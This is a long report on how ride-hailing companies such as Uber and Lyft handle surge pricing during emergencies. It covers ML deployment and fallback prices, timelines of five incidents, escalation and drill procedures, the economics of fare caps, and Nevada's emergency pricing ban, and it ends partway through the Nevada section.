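Lyft gives its pricing team more separation from other teams. Lyft once ran all its models in one shared system, according to ByteByteGo's *How Lyft Built an ML Platform That Serves Millions of Predictions*, which summarises an account by Lyft's engineers. One team's release could break another's models, and during an incident staff often could not tell who was responsible for what. Since 2022 each team has had its own service, code and release schedule. Baba and Mathur (2023) report in *Powering Millions of Real-time Decisions with Distributed Model Serving* that more than 40 teams relied on the new system.

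If a pricing model fails at Lyft, the fault should stay within the pricing team's service, and it is clear which engineer to call. But a team with its own release schedule can release too early. Uber guards against that by applying a minimum set of checks to every model.

Lyft also stores tests inside each model. An engineer supplies sample inputs and expected outputs, and the platform runs the tests whenever the model loads or someone proposes a code change. For a pricing model, one test could use the five-mile Boston trip, with an expected fare of $12.20. Another could use the same trip with a multiplier of 2.8 and an emergency cap of 1.5, with an expected fare of $18.30. The second test would block a release that failed to apply the cap.

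Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, uses shadow testing for the software that processes its data streams. *Enhancing Flink deployment with shadow testing* (2026) describes how Grab runs a new version beside the current one, for an hour by default, before releasing it. An hour can reveal a crash or an inability to handle the volume of data, but a pricing model needs testing for at least a full week to cover commuting, nightlife and quiet mornings.

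### Rollback and fallback prices

A team can roll back to an old model only if it is still available. In Uber's 2021 design, the prediction service regularly checked a central list of models, loaded new ones and removed retired ones. To save memory, the platform automatically retired models that had gone unused for longer than their owners specified. A pricing team would need to exempt the last working version from automatic retirement, or it might find during an incident that the platform had removed it.

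An emergency cap must also stay in force after a rollback. If engineers build the cap into the new version of a model, rolling back to the old version removes it, possibly during an emergency. A safer design applies the cap in a separate program, which runs after the model has calculated its price and stays in place whichever version is running.

Rollback does not help when the data feeding the model has failed, because every version needs that data. The company then needs a fallback price. Grab's *Context deadlines and how to set them* lists three general options for a service that gets no answer in time: a default value, a stored earlier value, or a simpler calculation. Grab's *Designing Resilient Systems* gives the example of using trigonometry to estimate a distance when the distance service has stopped working. Grab's engineers considered an inaccurate value far better than a failed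 request.

The choice has a large effect on the fare. Suppose the data stops arriving when the multiplier for the Boston trip is 2.8:

- If the software keeps the last multiplier, the rider pays $34.16, even if the surge ends a few minutes later.
- With a default multiplier of 1.0, the fare is $12.20, but nothing restrains demand. New York had a similar situation during the New Year's Eve outage.
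- With a fallback multiplier of 1.5, the rider pays $18.30.
- If the distance service has failed too and the straight-line distance is four miles instead of five, the normal fare falls to $10.96.

Keeping the last multiplier is reasonable for a minute or two, but it should then expire. In the 2015 fault, an old multiplier reached customers without a warning. Once it expires, a modest fixed multiplier is easier to defend than a surge price that isn't based on current data or a sudden return to normal fares.

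Lyft's talk *Building a best effort distributed fallback* reports that a simplified fallback service let the company complete 8,000 rides while its cloud provider was down. The talk's summary does not give the price riders paid.

Fallbacks can themselves fail because they rarely run. Amazon Web Services' *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* warns that they are hard to test because an artificial failure may not resemble a real one. Grab deliberately breaks parts of its system to see whether customers can still book a taxi. A pricing team could deliberately break its surge data feed and check the fare as well as the booking.

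### What people still decide

Automation carries out most of a release, but people set the limits it enforces. Uber's *Model Excellence Scores* (2024) explains that a designated team is responsible for each model. The model's owner sets the targets for accuracy and data quality, and the team receives the alerts and can adjust them to suit the task's urgency.

A poorly chosen limit can miss serious harm. If a fault triples one fare in every 100, the average fare rises by only 2%, so an alert set at 10% would not go off. A limit on the increase for any single trip would catch the fault. Teams also need to monitor the models that feed into theirs. Uber notifies the owners of connected models when one falls below its targets. If the travel-time model wrongly predicts 40 minutes instead of 20 for the Boston trip, the normal upfront price rises from $12.20 to $16.20 even though the pricing model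 has not changed.

People also decide when to stop a release. Uber's platform can block a high-risk model until staff resolve the problem, but the company does not explain who decides that a model is high-risk or who can lift the block. For pricing models, nobody whose deadline depends on the release should make those decisions. People should also choose the fallback price in advance, because it determines whether riders, drivers or the company bears the cost of a failure.

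None of these checks can show whether a fare is acceptable in an emergency, since a crowd fleeing an attack can produce the same counts as a crowd leaving a concert. The model calculates the high multiplier correctly, and the monitors detect no errors, delays or missing data. Rolling back to the old model would achieve little, because it would use the same counts and produce a similar fare. Trip requests might not fall either, since people in danger may pay whatever fare the app shows.

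Staff need a fare cap that works with every new pricing model. A company can test the cap before each release by running the model on records from past emergencies, switching on the cap and checking the final fares.

A ride-hailing company should label data from real emergencies. Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly, so a crisis on Monday could influence prices by the following weekend. Without labels, a model trained on the high fares that riders accepted while fleeing might overestimate what people will ordinarily pay.

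## Detecting an emergency and escalating the decision

An emergency price cap protects riders only after someone activates it. The override delay is the time from the start of an emergency until riders see corrected prices. It consists of the time taken to detect the event, confirm it, approve a response and apply the new price. Ride-hailing companies do not publish these times, but news reports, company statements and tweet time stamps make it possible to partly reconstruct the timelines of five emergencies in which Uber's fares rose.

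| Emergency | Start | Price reported | First company response | Override | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney siege, 15 December 2014 | Morning | 4 times normal, A$100 minimum | Tweet defending the higher fares | Exact time unknown; probably by 2:42 p.m. | Unknown, probably hours |
| Chelsea bombing, 17 September 2016 | Disputed: about 8:30 or 9:30 p.m. | Nearly 2 times normal | Tweet announcing the switch-off | 9:46 p.m. | About 75 or 16 minutes |
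| London Bridge attack, 3 June 2017 | About 10 p.m. | 2.1 times normal | Suspension of surge | About 10:50 p.m.; some riders dispute this | Nearly an hour |
| Brooklyn subway shooting, 12 April 2022 | About 8:30 a.m. | $68.49 and $85.05 for single trips | Surge off nearby, cap across the city | Unknown; before 4:08 p.m. | Unknown |
| Sydney rail failure, 8 March 2023 | Between 2:30 and 3 p.m. | A$216 for a A$20 trip | Cap on surge and messages to drivers | 3:45 p.m. | 45 to 75 minutes |

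### The Sydney siege of 2014

On a Monday morning in December 2014, an armed man took hostages in a café in Martin Place, in Sydney's central business district. Eight days later, Curran (2014) explained on Uber's behalf in *An Apology* that surge pricing had begun automatically as people hurried to leave the area. KQED's *Uber Blasted for 'Surge Pricing' During Sydney Crisis* describes fares at four times the usual rate, with a minimum of A$100 to leave the district. The app displayed the message "Demand is off the charts!" to riders.

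Uber's Sydney branch then defended the prices in a tweet, which said that everyone was concerned about events in the district and that fares had risen "to encourage more drivers to come online". According to Netimperative (2014), the tweet came several hours into the siege. After an outcry on social media, Uber offered free rides out of the district and promised to refund riders who had already paid surge prices.

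The reversal may have come about an hour after the tweet, but neither KQED nor Uber gives a time for it. When the technology site TNW (2014) reported the free rides, it linked to a tweet from Uber Sydney. Twitter builds the posting time into each tweet's identification number, which shows that the linked tweet was posted at about 2:42 p.m. in Sydney. Surge pricing had begun before noon, so if the linked tweet was the first announcement, riders faced surge prices for at least two hours and 42 minutes.

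Uber gave two accounts of its decision. On the day, it told the *New York Times* that it had capped the surge "as soon as we became aware of the situation", a statement TNW reproduced. But the Sydney branch had mentioned the situation in the same tweet that defended the fares, so at least some staff knew about it while surge pricing was still running. Curran's apology fits the evidence better: "We didn't stop surge pricing immediately. This was the wrong decision."

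Uber's staff in Sydney needed a rule telling them to stop the surge, or permission to stop it themselves, rather than a better alarm. Without either, they gave the company's usual explanation of surge pricing, which was accurate about drivers but badly suited to a hostage crisis. Curran promised that Uber would standardise a global policy.

### Chelsea and London Bridge

The next two emergencies came before Uber had set up a central team to carry out such a policy. In September 2016 a bomb injured dozens of people in Manhattan's Chelsea neighbourhood. Fares nearly doubled, according to *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing* (Roberts, 2016). At 9:46 p.m. Uber's New York account tweeted that the company had turned off surge pricing around the explosion, as Digital Trends reported.

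How fast that was depends on when the bomb went off. Roberts and Digital Trends both put the explosion at about 9:30 p.m., which gives a delay of 16 minutes, the shortest of the five. Other accounts put it at about 8:30 p.m., which makes the delay about 75 minutes. Riders kept complaining about high fares for up to three hours after the switch-off, though Roberts points out that they may have posted their complaints long after their rides. Only a record of the prices on riders' phones could show when the change reached them, because the tweet shows just when Uber announced it.

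On a Saturday night in June 2017, three attackers drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and stabbed people in nearby Borough Market. One rider posted a screenshot of an Uber fare at 2.1 times the normal price. Tom Elvidge, Uber's general manager in London, said the company suspended surge pricing at around 10:50 p.m. *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017) describes this as nearly an hour after the attack began. Police had killed the attackers within eight minutes of the first emergency call, so the violence was over well before Uber suspended surge pricing.

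Some riders disputed the time Elvidge gave. ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack* mentions one who claimed that surge pricing continued past midnight and another who complained of charges of up to ten times the normal fare. Elvidge said Uber first suspended surge pricing around the attacks and extended the suspension to all of central London "shortly afterwards". This may explain part of the disagreement, since people who had walked a mile from the bridge before opening the app could have been outside the first boundary. It would not explain a surge in central London after midnight, and neither side published trip records that would settle the matter.

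### Brooklyn and the Sydney rail failure

Jeong reports in *As Demand Rises After NYC Shooting, Prices Soar* that a gunman opened fire on a Brooklyn subway train at about 8:30 a.m. on 12 April 2022. By then, Uber had a security centre working around the clock. City officials sent emergency alerts telling people to avoid the area around the 36th Street station. Davalos (2022) reports in *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* that fares on Uber and Lyft spiked after those alerts. An official warning that could have triggered a cap on fares was therefore already public when prices rose.

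Both companies turned off surge pricing in Sunset Park, the neighbourhood around the station, and Uber also capped prices across the city. Neither said when it made these changes. Latin Times describes riders' screenshots of two trips from Sunset Park, one to Queens for $68.49 and one to Manhattan for $85.05 at around 10:40 a.m. If the second fare included a surge, that rider was still seeing it more than two hours after the shooting, but heavy traffic could also explain a high upfront price. The only firm limit is that both companies had acted by 4:08 p.m., when Davalos's report appeared.

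The fifth case was a rail failure in Sydney and involved no violence. On 8 March 2023 the radio system that connects the city's trains to their control centre failed, and every train stopped for 90 minutes just before the afternoon peak. The New Daily (2023) reported that 250,000 commuters were stranded and quoted one who saw a fare of A$216, 10.8 times the usual A$20. Other commuters reported paying up to A$500 for trips that usually cost about A$40, but that comparison may be unreliable. Triple M's *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage* describes a trip that cost A$500 from the city centre to Mount Annan, an outer suburb for which A$40 would be a surprisingly low normal fare.

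The New Daily understood that surge pricing ran from 2:45 to 3:45 p.m., when Uber added a cap. It also reported that the all-clear came just after 4 p.m., which means the trains stopped soon after 2:30. Triple M reported that they stopped at around 3 p.m. Uber therefore added the cap about 45 to 75 minutes after the trains stopped.

Uber blamed the state's transport agency, Transport for NSW, for part of that delay. The agency had alerted Uber to citywide problems in the past, but this time it did not do so "until well after it began", according to Uber's statement in 2GB's *Uber shifts blame onto Sydney Trains after price surge outrage*. Uber said it lowered and capped the surge as soon as its team learned of the disruption.

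### Where the time went

Uber said that it acted immediately, or almost immediately, once it knew about the emergencies in Chelsea, London and Sydney. If that is true, approving and applying an override took little time, and nearly all the delay came before anyone responsible had noticed the emergency. Uber has not published when it learned of any of them, so nobody outside the company can check. Riders are waiting from the start of an emergency, but a company that measures its response time from when its staff learn of it can report a fast response even if they took an hour to notice.

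The 2023 case is the most awkward for Uber. Trains had stopped across the whole city that afternoon, and Uber's own software was recording the resulting fares, which reached ten times the normal level. Uber said later that year that it had monitored public transport around the clock "for several years" and had processes for limiting surge during major outages. Either that monitoring did not detect that a network serving more than a million journeys a day had stopped, or the warning did not reach someone who could cap fares.

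Experts in artificial intelligence told the Australian broadcaster SBS that the software could easily have prevented the extreme fares. SBS's headline, *'One line of code' could have fixed Uber's surge pricing*, is fair if the fix is a maximum price. A permanent cap of three times the normal fare would have held the A$216 trip to A$60, even if nobody knew about the trains. Recognising the emergency takes more than a line of code, but a sudden surge across dozens of districts, with no concert or holiday to explain it, is a good reason to alert a person.

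These five cases are also a biased sample. When staff cap fares within two minutes of an explosion, few riders see a high price and no newspaper writes about it. The public record therefore shows how slow a response can be, but is weak evidence of the typical response time.

### From city offices to regional security centres

In the first three emergencies, the people speaking for Uber were local. Tweets about Sydney and New York came from Uber's accounts for those cities, and London's general manager announced the suspension there. This suggests that city teams made the decisions, although Uber has not said who had the authority. A city team knows the area, but its members may be asleep, busy or unsure whether head office would approve.

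In September 2018, nearly four years after Curran's promise, Uber announced a different arrangement. A single Global Security Center would monitor every area where the company operated, around the clock, and cap prices in an emergency. Edelstein (2018), in *Uber Tasks Centralized Response Team With Monitoring Prices During Disasters*, describes a staff of security and disaster specialists who together spoke a dozen languages. A report carried by Techyes says that the centre's emergency staff would make "all decisions", including whether to cap surge pricing or suspend service. It also says that Uber had applied its earlier policy unevenly.

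Under the new system, riders could use the app to report a disaster that was under way if no cap had taken effect, according to Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018). Such reports are useful for events that never reach the news, but people fleeing danger will rarely stop to send one.

Uber has since expanded from one centre to four regional security centres, each open 24 hours a day. Their staff can cap fares at once in any area where they judge that a major emergency "may have occurred". That wording sets a low standard of proof, but the policy does not require a cap. Someone must still assess the alarm before fares are capped, and Uber does not say how long the assessment should take, who carries it out or whether one employee can complete it alone.

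Regional centres should combine some advantages of the two earlier arrangements. They have staff awake at all hours, who are more likely than a single worldwide team to know the language and the local authorities. But these staff are still far from the event and depend on what others tell them. The local employees who tweeted during the Sydney siege knew about it because it was happening in their own city.

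### The New South Wales agreement

After the rail failure of March 2023, the government of New South Wales set out to shorten that chain. Its transport minister, Jo Haylen, blamed a lack of coordination between the railway and companies such as Uber. Later that year, an agreement between the government and Uber made the company part of the official incident response process at the Transport Management Centre, the control room where the state handles transport disruptions.

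*The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* (NSW Government) sets out the main terms. Uber's regional security centre received a named contact in the control room so that each side could reach the other quickly. Uber agreed to limit surge pricing during disruptions until alternative transport was in place and demand had fallen, and to message drivers immediately when something went wrong on the network. Uber says its security staff also receive real-time updates from the government.

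The statement does not give a number for the limit, but Dettre and Costin report in *Aust-first deal limits Uber charges in train meltdowns* that Haylen, announcing the deal, said fares would rise to no more than twice the regular rate. Under that limit, the A$20 trip that cost A$216 in March would have cost at most A$40. Dettre and Costin also report that the deal formalised a previously informal channel. This fits Uber's complaint that the agency had warned it about earlier disruptions but not this one. An informal arrangement can fail when the person who usually makes the call is busy with the emergency.

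Uber and the government first used the process the week before they announced it, when a building caught fire beside Sydney's Central station. The government said Uber "acted immediately", but gave no times. The agreement covered only Uber, but the state's commissioner for ride-hailing services, Anthony Wing, was to explore similar deals with other companies, such as DiDi.

A strike in January 2025 tested the limit on prices more than the speed of the response, since the unions had announced their action and Uber was already in contact with the transport agency. Uber capped surge pricing on both the Wednesday and the Thursday. Fares still rose, as Packer, in *‘Not fair’: Uber fare prices double as trains cancelled amid rail dispute*, found:

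| Trip | Usual fare | Fare during the strike | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersham to Surry Hills | A$18 | A$38 | 2.1 |
| First rider's report | A$30 | A$55 | 1.8 |
| Second rider's report | A$14 | A$35 | 2.5 |

Two of the three are above Haylen's limit. This does not prove Uber broke it, because an upfront price also rises with traffic and the riders may have remembered a fare from a quiet hour. Uber declined to say what the cap was, so riders could not tell whether a high fare was due to heavy traffic under a working cap or to a cap that had failed.

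The failure of 20 May 2025 exposed a different weakness. An overhead wire broke near Homebush station, a busy junction in western Sydney, and disrupted nearly the whole rail network for two days. The government appointed three outside experts to investigate, and Schott, Walsh and Armstrong (2025), in *Independent Rail Review*, reconstructed the response almost minute by minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
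| 2:28 p.m. | The wire fails |
| 2:56 p.m. | A train with about 300 passengers stops under the broken wire |
| 3:02 p.m. | The railway declares a critical incident |
| 3:46 p.m. | The railway raises it to a crisis, the highest level |
| 6:15 p.m. | The crisis management team holds its first meeting |

The railway asked the Transport Management Centre for 17 buses, but it never formally escalated the crisis to the transport agency, which had a plan for coordinating all forms of transport. One passenger from the stranded train, whom the review calls Jane Everage, left Homebush with her phone almost dead and found no extra buses. She paid A$80 for an Uber to Central station, though that fare alone does not show whether a fare cap was in force.

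Uber's direct line runs to the Transport Management Centre, so how soon Uber is warned depends on how quickly the railway informs that centre. If the contact there had waited for the railway to declare a crisis, the call to Uber would have come 50 minutes after the train stopped. The request for buses could have served as an earlier signal. A better agreement would list such events as triggers, so that a request for replacement buses during the evening peak automatically alerts the security centre.

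### What each minute costs

Suppose that riders in the affected part of a city book 600 trips an hour, or ten a minute. Staff take 15 minutes to detect an emergency, ten to confirm it, ten to obtain approval and five to apply a cap:

delay = 15 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 40 minutes

trips priced before the correction = 600 × 40 ÷ 60 = 400

These times are illustrative, but a total of 40 minutes is close to the shortest estimate for Sydney in 2023. The company can save the ten minutes of approval by giving duty staff written permission in advance to apply a cap of a set size over a limited area (pre-authorisation). It can save another ten minutes if staff apply the cap as soon as they see a credible report and confirm the report afterwards. A direct alert from a transport control room shortens the longest step.

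| Procedure | Detect | Confirm first | Approve | Apply | Delay | Trips at surge prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm, then ask a manager | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 400 |
| Confirm, then use a pre-authorised cap | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 300 |
| Cap first, confirm afterwards | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 200 |
| Direct alert, cap first | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 80 |

Pre-authorisation spares 100 riders, acting before confirmation spares another 100, and the direct alert spares a further 120. The contact in the New South Wales control room is therefore worth having, even though it doesn't change Uber's internal approvals.

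The calculation assumes a steady flow of trips. In an emergency, bookings usually rise as news spreads and other transport stops. If they climb evenly from 600 an hour at the start to 1,200 an hour after 40 minutes, the software prices 600 trips before the correction under the slowest procedure, instead of 400. It prices 250 of them in the first 20 minutes and 350 in the next 20. The wait for a manager comes late in the sequence, when the most people are trying to leave.

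### Acting first or confirming first

The argument for confirming an emergency before capping fares is that many early reports are wrong. Fireworks can sound like gunfire, and an old video can circulate as if it were new. A mistaken cap reduces drivers' earnings and stops high fares from limiting demand, so riders wait longer. Riders could also abuse a system that acts on their reports without checking them, since anyone facing a high fare would have a reason to report a false emergency.

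In an example with the same 600 trips an hour, a normal fare of $20 and a surge multiplier of 2.0, an emergency cap of 1.5 lowers each fare from $40 to $30. If staff impose the cap before checking the report, it takes effect after 20 minutes. They finish checking after 25 minutes, find that the report was false and need another five minutes to remove the cap. The mistake reduces 100 fares by a total of $1,000 over the ten minutes the cap is in force.

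If the emergency is real, acting first brings the cap in 20 minutes sooner than the slowest procedure and saves 200 riders $10 each, or $2,000 in all. Let p be the probability that a report is true. Acting first does more good than harm when:

p × $2,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

This holds when p is above one third. If the comparison is with a team that confirms first but already has permission to act, the saving in a real emergency is only $1,000, and the threshold rises to one half. Staff do not need to be certain in either case.

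The case for acting first is stronger when harms other than lost money are counted. A company can refund an overcharge the next day, but that doesn't help someone who saw the price and decided to walk. It can also reimburse drivers for the $1,000 that a false alarm costs them, which is small compared with the damage that each of the five emergencies did to Uber's reputation. Asked in Dettre and Costin's report what Uber gained from the New South Wales deal, Haylen answered "reputational protection".

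Staff can reasonably cap prices before an emergency is confirmed if the cap is moderate and covers a limited area. They should seek confirmation before stopping the service altogether, because that could strand people if the report turned out to be false. Rider reports should alert an employee to an incident, and one other sign, such as a police message or an unexplained jump in requests, should be enough for a provisional cap. Uber's present wording allows this, since a centre may cap prices when an emergency "may have occurred", but it would be stronger if it said that staff should normally do so.

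### A workable escalation path

Uber has not published its chain of command for price overrides. The following path is a recommendation, and its time limits are illustrative.

| Task | Person responsible | Authority | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Analyst at the regional centre | Opens an incident on an official alert, a control-room call, rider reports or an unexplained surge | The alarm goes to a second analyst after one minute |
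| Act | Shift leader | Applies a pre-authorised cap alone | The analyst may apply it after two minutes |
| Confirm | Second analyst | Checks with police, the transport control room or local staff | The cap stays on and another regional centre takes over the checks |
| Inform | Communications officer | Tells the city manager, pricing engineers, driver support and the government contact | The officer leaves a message and nobody waits for a reply |
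| Decide | Executive on call | Widens, changes or ends the override | The next executive on the list decides after five minutes |

The most important entry keeps the price cap in place while staff look for confirmation. With a provisional cap that expired automatically, surge pricing would return in the middle of an attack if nobody answered the phone. The cap should stay in place until a named person decides to end it.

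The city manager is among the people to inform but cannot delay the first cap. The manager's local knowledge matters for the next decision, such as whether to extend the capped area to the far side of a closed bridge. Telling press staff early would also prevent a repeat of the 2014 tweet, in which staff defended prices that the company was about to withdraw.

Sydney's railway provides a benchmark for these roles, although its procedures were not written for pricing teams. It sorts incidents into three levels. An incident manager handles a routine problem, such as a sick passenger. The duty control manager takes charge of a critical incident, with a team to assist. A member of the executive leads in a crisis. Each level has one leader, and team members take separate tasks and report back. A ride-hailing company could similarly treat a flooded street as routine, a confirmed shooting as critical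 and a disaster lasting several days as a crisis.

Such a structure can fail even when it has been formally documented, as it did in the May 2025 response. Schott and colleagues criticised the managers for doing tasks one at a time and debating the correct procedure before starting each one. The crisis team took almost two and a half hours to meet, partly because the train disruption had stopped its members from reaching the control room and nobody had agreed on an alternative. People outside the response kept ringing the key staff, whose phones were constantly engaged. The team's minutes had a place for a communications coordinator but listed nobody as attending in that role.

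Several of these problems also arise in a pricing emergency. The security centre needs a phone line whose number is not given to the press office or to managers who are merely curious. Its plan should name a deputy for every role, and the team should be able to work together remotely from the start. Staff can confirm the emergency, message drivers and call officials at the same time, since none of these tasks depends on the others.

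Railway staff must take some emergency steps in order, because letting passengers onto the track before cutting the power could kill them. A ride-hailing company has less reason for caution because it can reverse a cap on fares within minutes. It can therefore copy the railway's clear roles without copying the approvals that precede the railway's most dangerous steps.

### Measuring each step in a drill

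A written escalation path names who should act, but people have to practise it to find out how long they take. Schott and colleagues recommended regular simulated exercises for the railway and, at least once a year, a joint crisis exercise across all forms of transport, run by an outside expert and with senior executives taking part. Transport for NSW's *Sydney Trains reliability action plan* (2025) assigned Dave Owens, a former head of the state's emergency operations, to develop an ongoing programme of exercises. Since Uber is part of the state's incident response process, such an exercise should include its regional security centre.

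For a pricing drill, the organiser sends a simulated alert at a recorded time and notes five more times:

- when an analyst opens the incident
- when the second analyst confirms it
- when someone authorises the cap
- when the software accepts the command
- when test phones in the area show the capped fare

The gaps between the recorded times show how long each step took. In a cap-first procedure, the confirmation should come after the authorisation. If it comes earlier in a drill, staff are still waiting for permission or certainty. The last time has to come from phones, since some may still show an old price, as in the 2015 fault. The organiser can use test accounts in a closed copy of the pricing system so that nobody's real fare changes.

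The company should report its slowest drill as well as the typical one. Suppose five drills take 12, 13, 14, 15 and 48 minutes. The median is 14 minutes, but the 48-minute drill may have taken place at 4 a.m. on a public holiday with one person on duty. At ten trips a minute, 480 trips would go through at surge prices during a delay that long. A company that holds every drill on a weekday afternoon would not find this problem.

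Some exercises should leave out someone the plan depends on. For example, the organiser can tell the shift leader not to answer and measure how long the analyst waits before applying the cap. Other exercises should use a false report to test whether staff promptly remove an unnecessary cap. The review also recommended that the railway employ enough control-room staff to leave time for training and for discussing past incidents.

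Staff should record the same times in real emergencies as in drills, starting with the time of the event itself. The company could then compare its drills with its actual responses, and a regulator could check any claim by the company that it acted as soon as it knew of the emergency.

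## Choosing between a cap, a switch-off, free rides and suspension

Staff responding to an emergency have to choose what replaces the surge price. A price cap limits the surge multiplier but still allows some surge. A switch-off sets the multiplier to 1.0, so everyone pays the normal fare. The company can also make rides free, as Uber did during the Sydney siege, or suspend the service so nobody can book. With any of the first three options, the company can pay drivers more than they would normally earn from the lower fare.

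The table compares these options for a trip that normally costs $20, when the software would set a multiplier of 3.0. It assumes the company takes 25% of the fare, and it leaves out tolls, taxes and other fees.

| Override | Rider pays | Driver receives | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $45 | Keeps $15 |
| Cap of 1.5 | $30 | $22.50 | Keeps $7.50 |
| Cap of 1.5, driver paid as if surge were 3.0 | $30 | $45 | Adds $15 |
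| Switch-off | $20 | $15 | Keeps $5 |
| Free ride, driver paid for a normal trip | $0 | $15 | Adds $15 |
| Free ride, driver paid as if surge were 3.0 | $0 | $45 | Adds $45 |
| Suspension | No trip | $0 | $0 |

Every override that cuts the fare risks longer waits, and free rides carry the greatest risk. The increase in waiting time depends on how strongly riders and drivers respond to prices.

### The New Year's Eve outage

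At 1:24 a.m. on 1 January 2015, one of Uber's busiest times of the year, a technical fault stopped its surge calculation across New York City for 26 minutes. In the part of Manhattan that Hall and colleagues studied, the multiplier fell from 2.7 to 1.0, so a trip that would have cost $54 cost its normal $20. Riders quickly took the available cars. Waits then lengthened, and the share of requests that ended in a trip fell steeply.

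In the abstract that Uber published for the study, Hall and colleagues report that waits rose to eight minutes and that 25% of requests went unfulfilled. Some later accounts reverse this and say that only 25% were filled. In the full paper, Hall and colleagues show the completion rate only as a chart and write that "most were left without a ride at all", which conflicts with their abstract. The better figure is 25% unfulfilled, because the abstract is the only place where they give a number in writing.

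Hall and colleagues contrast that night with the Ariana Grande concert of March 2015, when surge pricing worked and the average wait was 2.6 minutes. They chose the concert because drivers could predict both events, but the two crowds were very different. The multiplier never went above 1.8 for the concert, whereas on New Year's Eve it had already reached 2.7 before the fault. Drivers also wanted to celebrate the New Year. The researchers' ties to Uber are another reason for caution, although Nosko took no payment from the company.

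It is better to compare the outage with the minutes just before it, since the crowd was the same and the fault was unrelated to demand. Even this evidence is weak. The paper measures completed requests in 15-minute blocks, and if those blocks start on the quarter-hour, only one falls wholly within the outage. The fault also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working, so the paper's claim that some had left is only a supposition.

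Waits can grow even if every driver keeps working. In *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (2018), Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl explain that when a company runs out of idle cars nearby, it sends drivers to distant riders. Drivers then spend more time on pick-ups and earn less, so some stop working and the shortage gets worse.

The two waits that Hall and colleagues report can illustrate the first step. Suppose 100 drivers each carry riders on 20-minute trips without a break:

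trips per hour = 100 × 60 ÷ (20 + pick-up time)

With a pick-up time of 2.6 minutes, they complete about 265 trips an hour. With eight minutes, they complete about 214, or 19% fewer.

The outage is evidence about the effects of a full switch-off at peak demand. A cap of 2.0 that night would have cut the $54 fare to $40 instead of $20 and held back more requests than the switch-off did.

### How far drivers respond

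If high prices bring in many more cars, a cap means losing those cars. If high prices mainly discourage riders, a cap changes who gets a car more than how many people travel. In the 2015 measurements by Chen and colleagues, surge pricing reduced demand much more than it increased supply, which points towards the second possibility.

Chen and colleagues compared periods when one area's multiplier was at least 0.2 above its neighbours' with periods when all the areas had the same multiplier. In one Manhattan area, the share of newly available cars that appeared there rose from 18% to 20% during a surge. Cars already on the road followed Uber's theory less closely. In five of the six areas, a larger share of them left during a surge, and only three areas attracted more cars from neighbouring areas. Chen and colleagues suggest that riders had learned to wait a few minutes for the price to drop,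 which left some drivers idle. They also warn that surge pricing could have a different effect across a whole city.

*Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018) found a stronger response. It compared drivers in ten cities who lost the surge map during an outage with others who could still see it. Seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves, and it drew them towards higher prices. Uber supplied the data, but this comparison is a better way to measure drivers' response than tracking anonymous cars that appear and disappear. But it shows drivers moving between neighbourhoods, and a car that moves to one neighbourhood is no longer available in another.

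Neither study covers an emergency. In the first minutes after an explosion, few drivers can arrive in time whatever the pay, and frightened people may accept any price. A high fare then has little effect on supply or demand, so switching off surge pricing does little harm. After an hour or two, drivers have had time to respond and riders to find alternatives, so the price has more effect.

A company with driverless taxis would not need to persuade drivers, since it moves the cars itself. In *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties*, Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) simulated such a fleet with data from Manhattan. A fixed penalty for prices above a threshold cut the share of travellers facing excessive prices from 22% to 1%. In separate simulations, they penalised the operator for serving too few people in each district. This penalty worked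 best when the fleet had spare cars, and shortages persisted at busy times.

### Who gains from surge pricing

Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber's data to model riders, drivers and how they are matched, and compared surge pricing with rates that Uber chooses but keeps the same at all times. For every $100 of gross revenue, surge pricing made riders $3.57 better off, while drivers lost $0.98 and Uber lost $0.50 in current profit. Riders at all income levels gained. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women. A study in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, reported in South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, similarly found that surge pricing helped part-time drivers and reduced full-time drivers' earnings.

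Riders can gain from surge pricing because it allows lower fares at quiet times. A theoretical model by Cachon, Daniels and Lobel, described in Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber's surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017), depends on this effect, and Castillo and colleagues predict that a permanent ban would make fares high all the time. This is a good argument against a permanent ban but a poor one against a brief cap, because an emergency override lasts only hours or days, which is too short for a company to reset its normal fares.

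*Impact of Congestion Charge and Minimum Wage on TNCs* (2020) summarises work by Zha and colleagues, whose model gave a contrasting result for the busiest periods. They found that surge pricing generally raised revenue for companies and drivers but could leave riders worse off when prices surged steeply, which is when staff are most likely to consider an override.

### Nevada's ban

Nevada kept surge pricing switched off for more than a year. Since September 2015, regulations published by the Nevada Legislature have prohibited ride-hailing companies from charging more than their registered base rate during an emergency, and the governor's Covid declaration in March 2020 triggered that rule statewide. Uber blames the ban for the fall in reliability in Las Vegas and incorrectly describes it as part of the city's response to Covid.

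The state had intended it for much shorter events. David Newton, a commissioner at the Nevada Transportation Authority, gave the mass shooting of 1 October 2017 as an example in KNPR's *Uber, Lyft Driver Shortages Make Getting Around Town Harder* (2021). The aim was to protect people who were all trying to leave an area at once.

Las Vegas had a shortage of rides in 2021. Uber said drivers completed only 50% of requested rides there that April, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Sisolak rolls back restrictions on Uber pricing*. The transport authority reported that peak waits had risen by 225% since March 2021 and that some riders waited 30 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Sisolak lifts ban on ride-share surge pricing*. Some people turned to unlicensed drivers who shouted for customers outside resorts. Nevada's Taxicab Authority estimated that seven out of ten rides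 were illegal cash rides.

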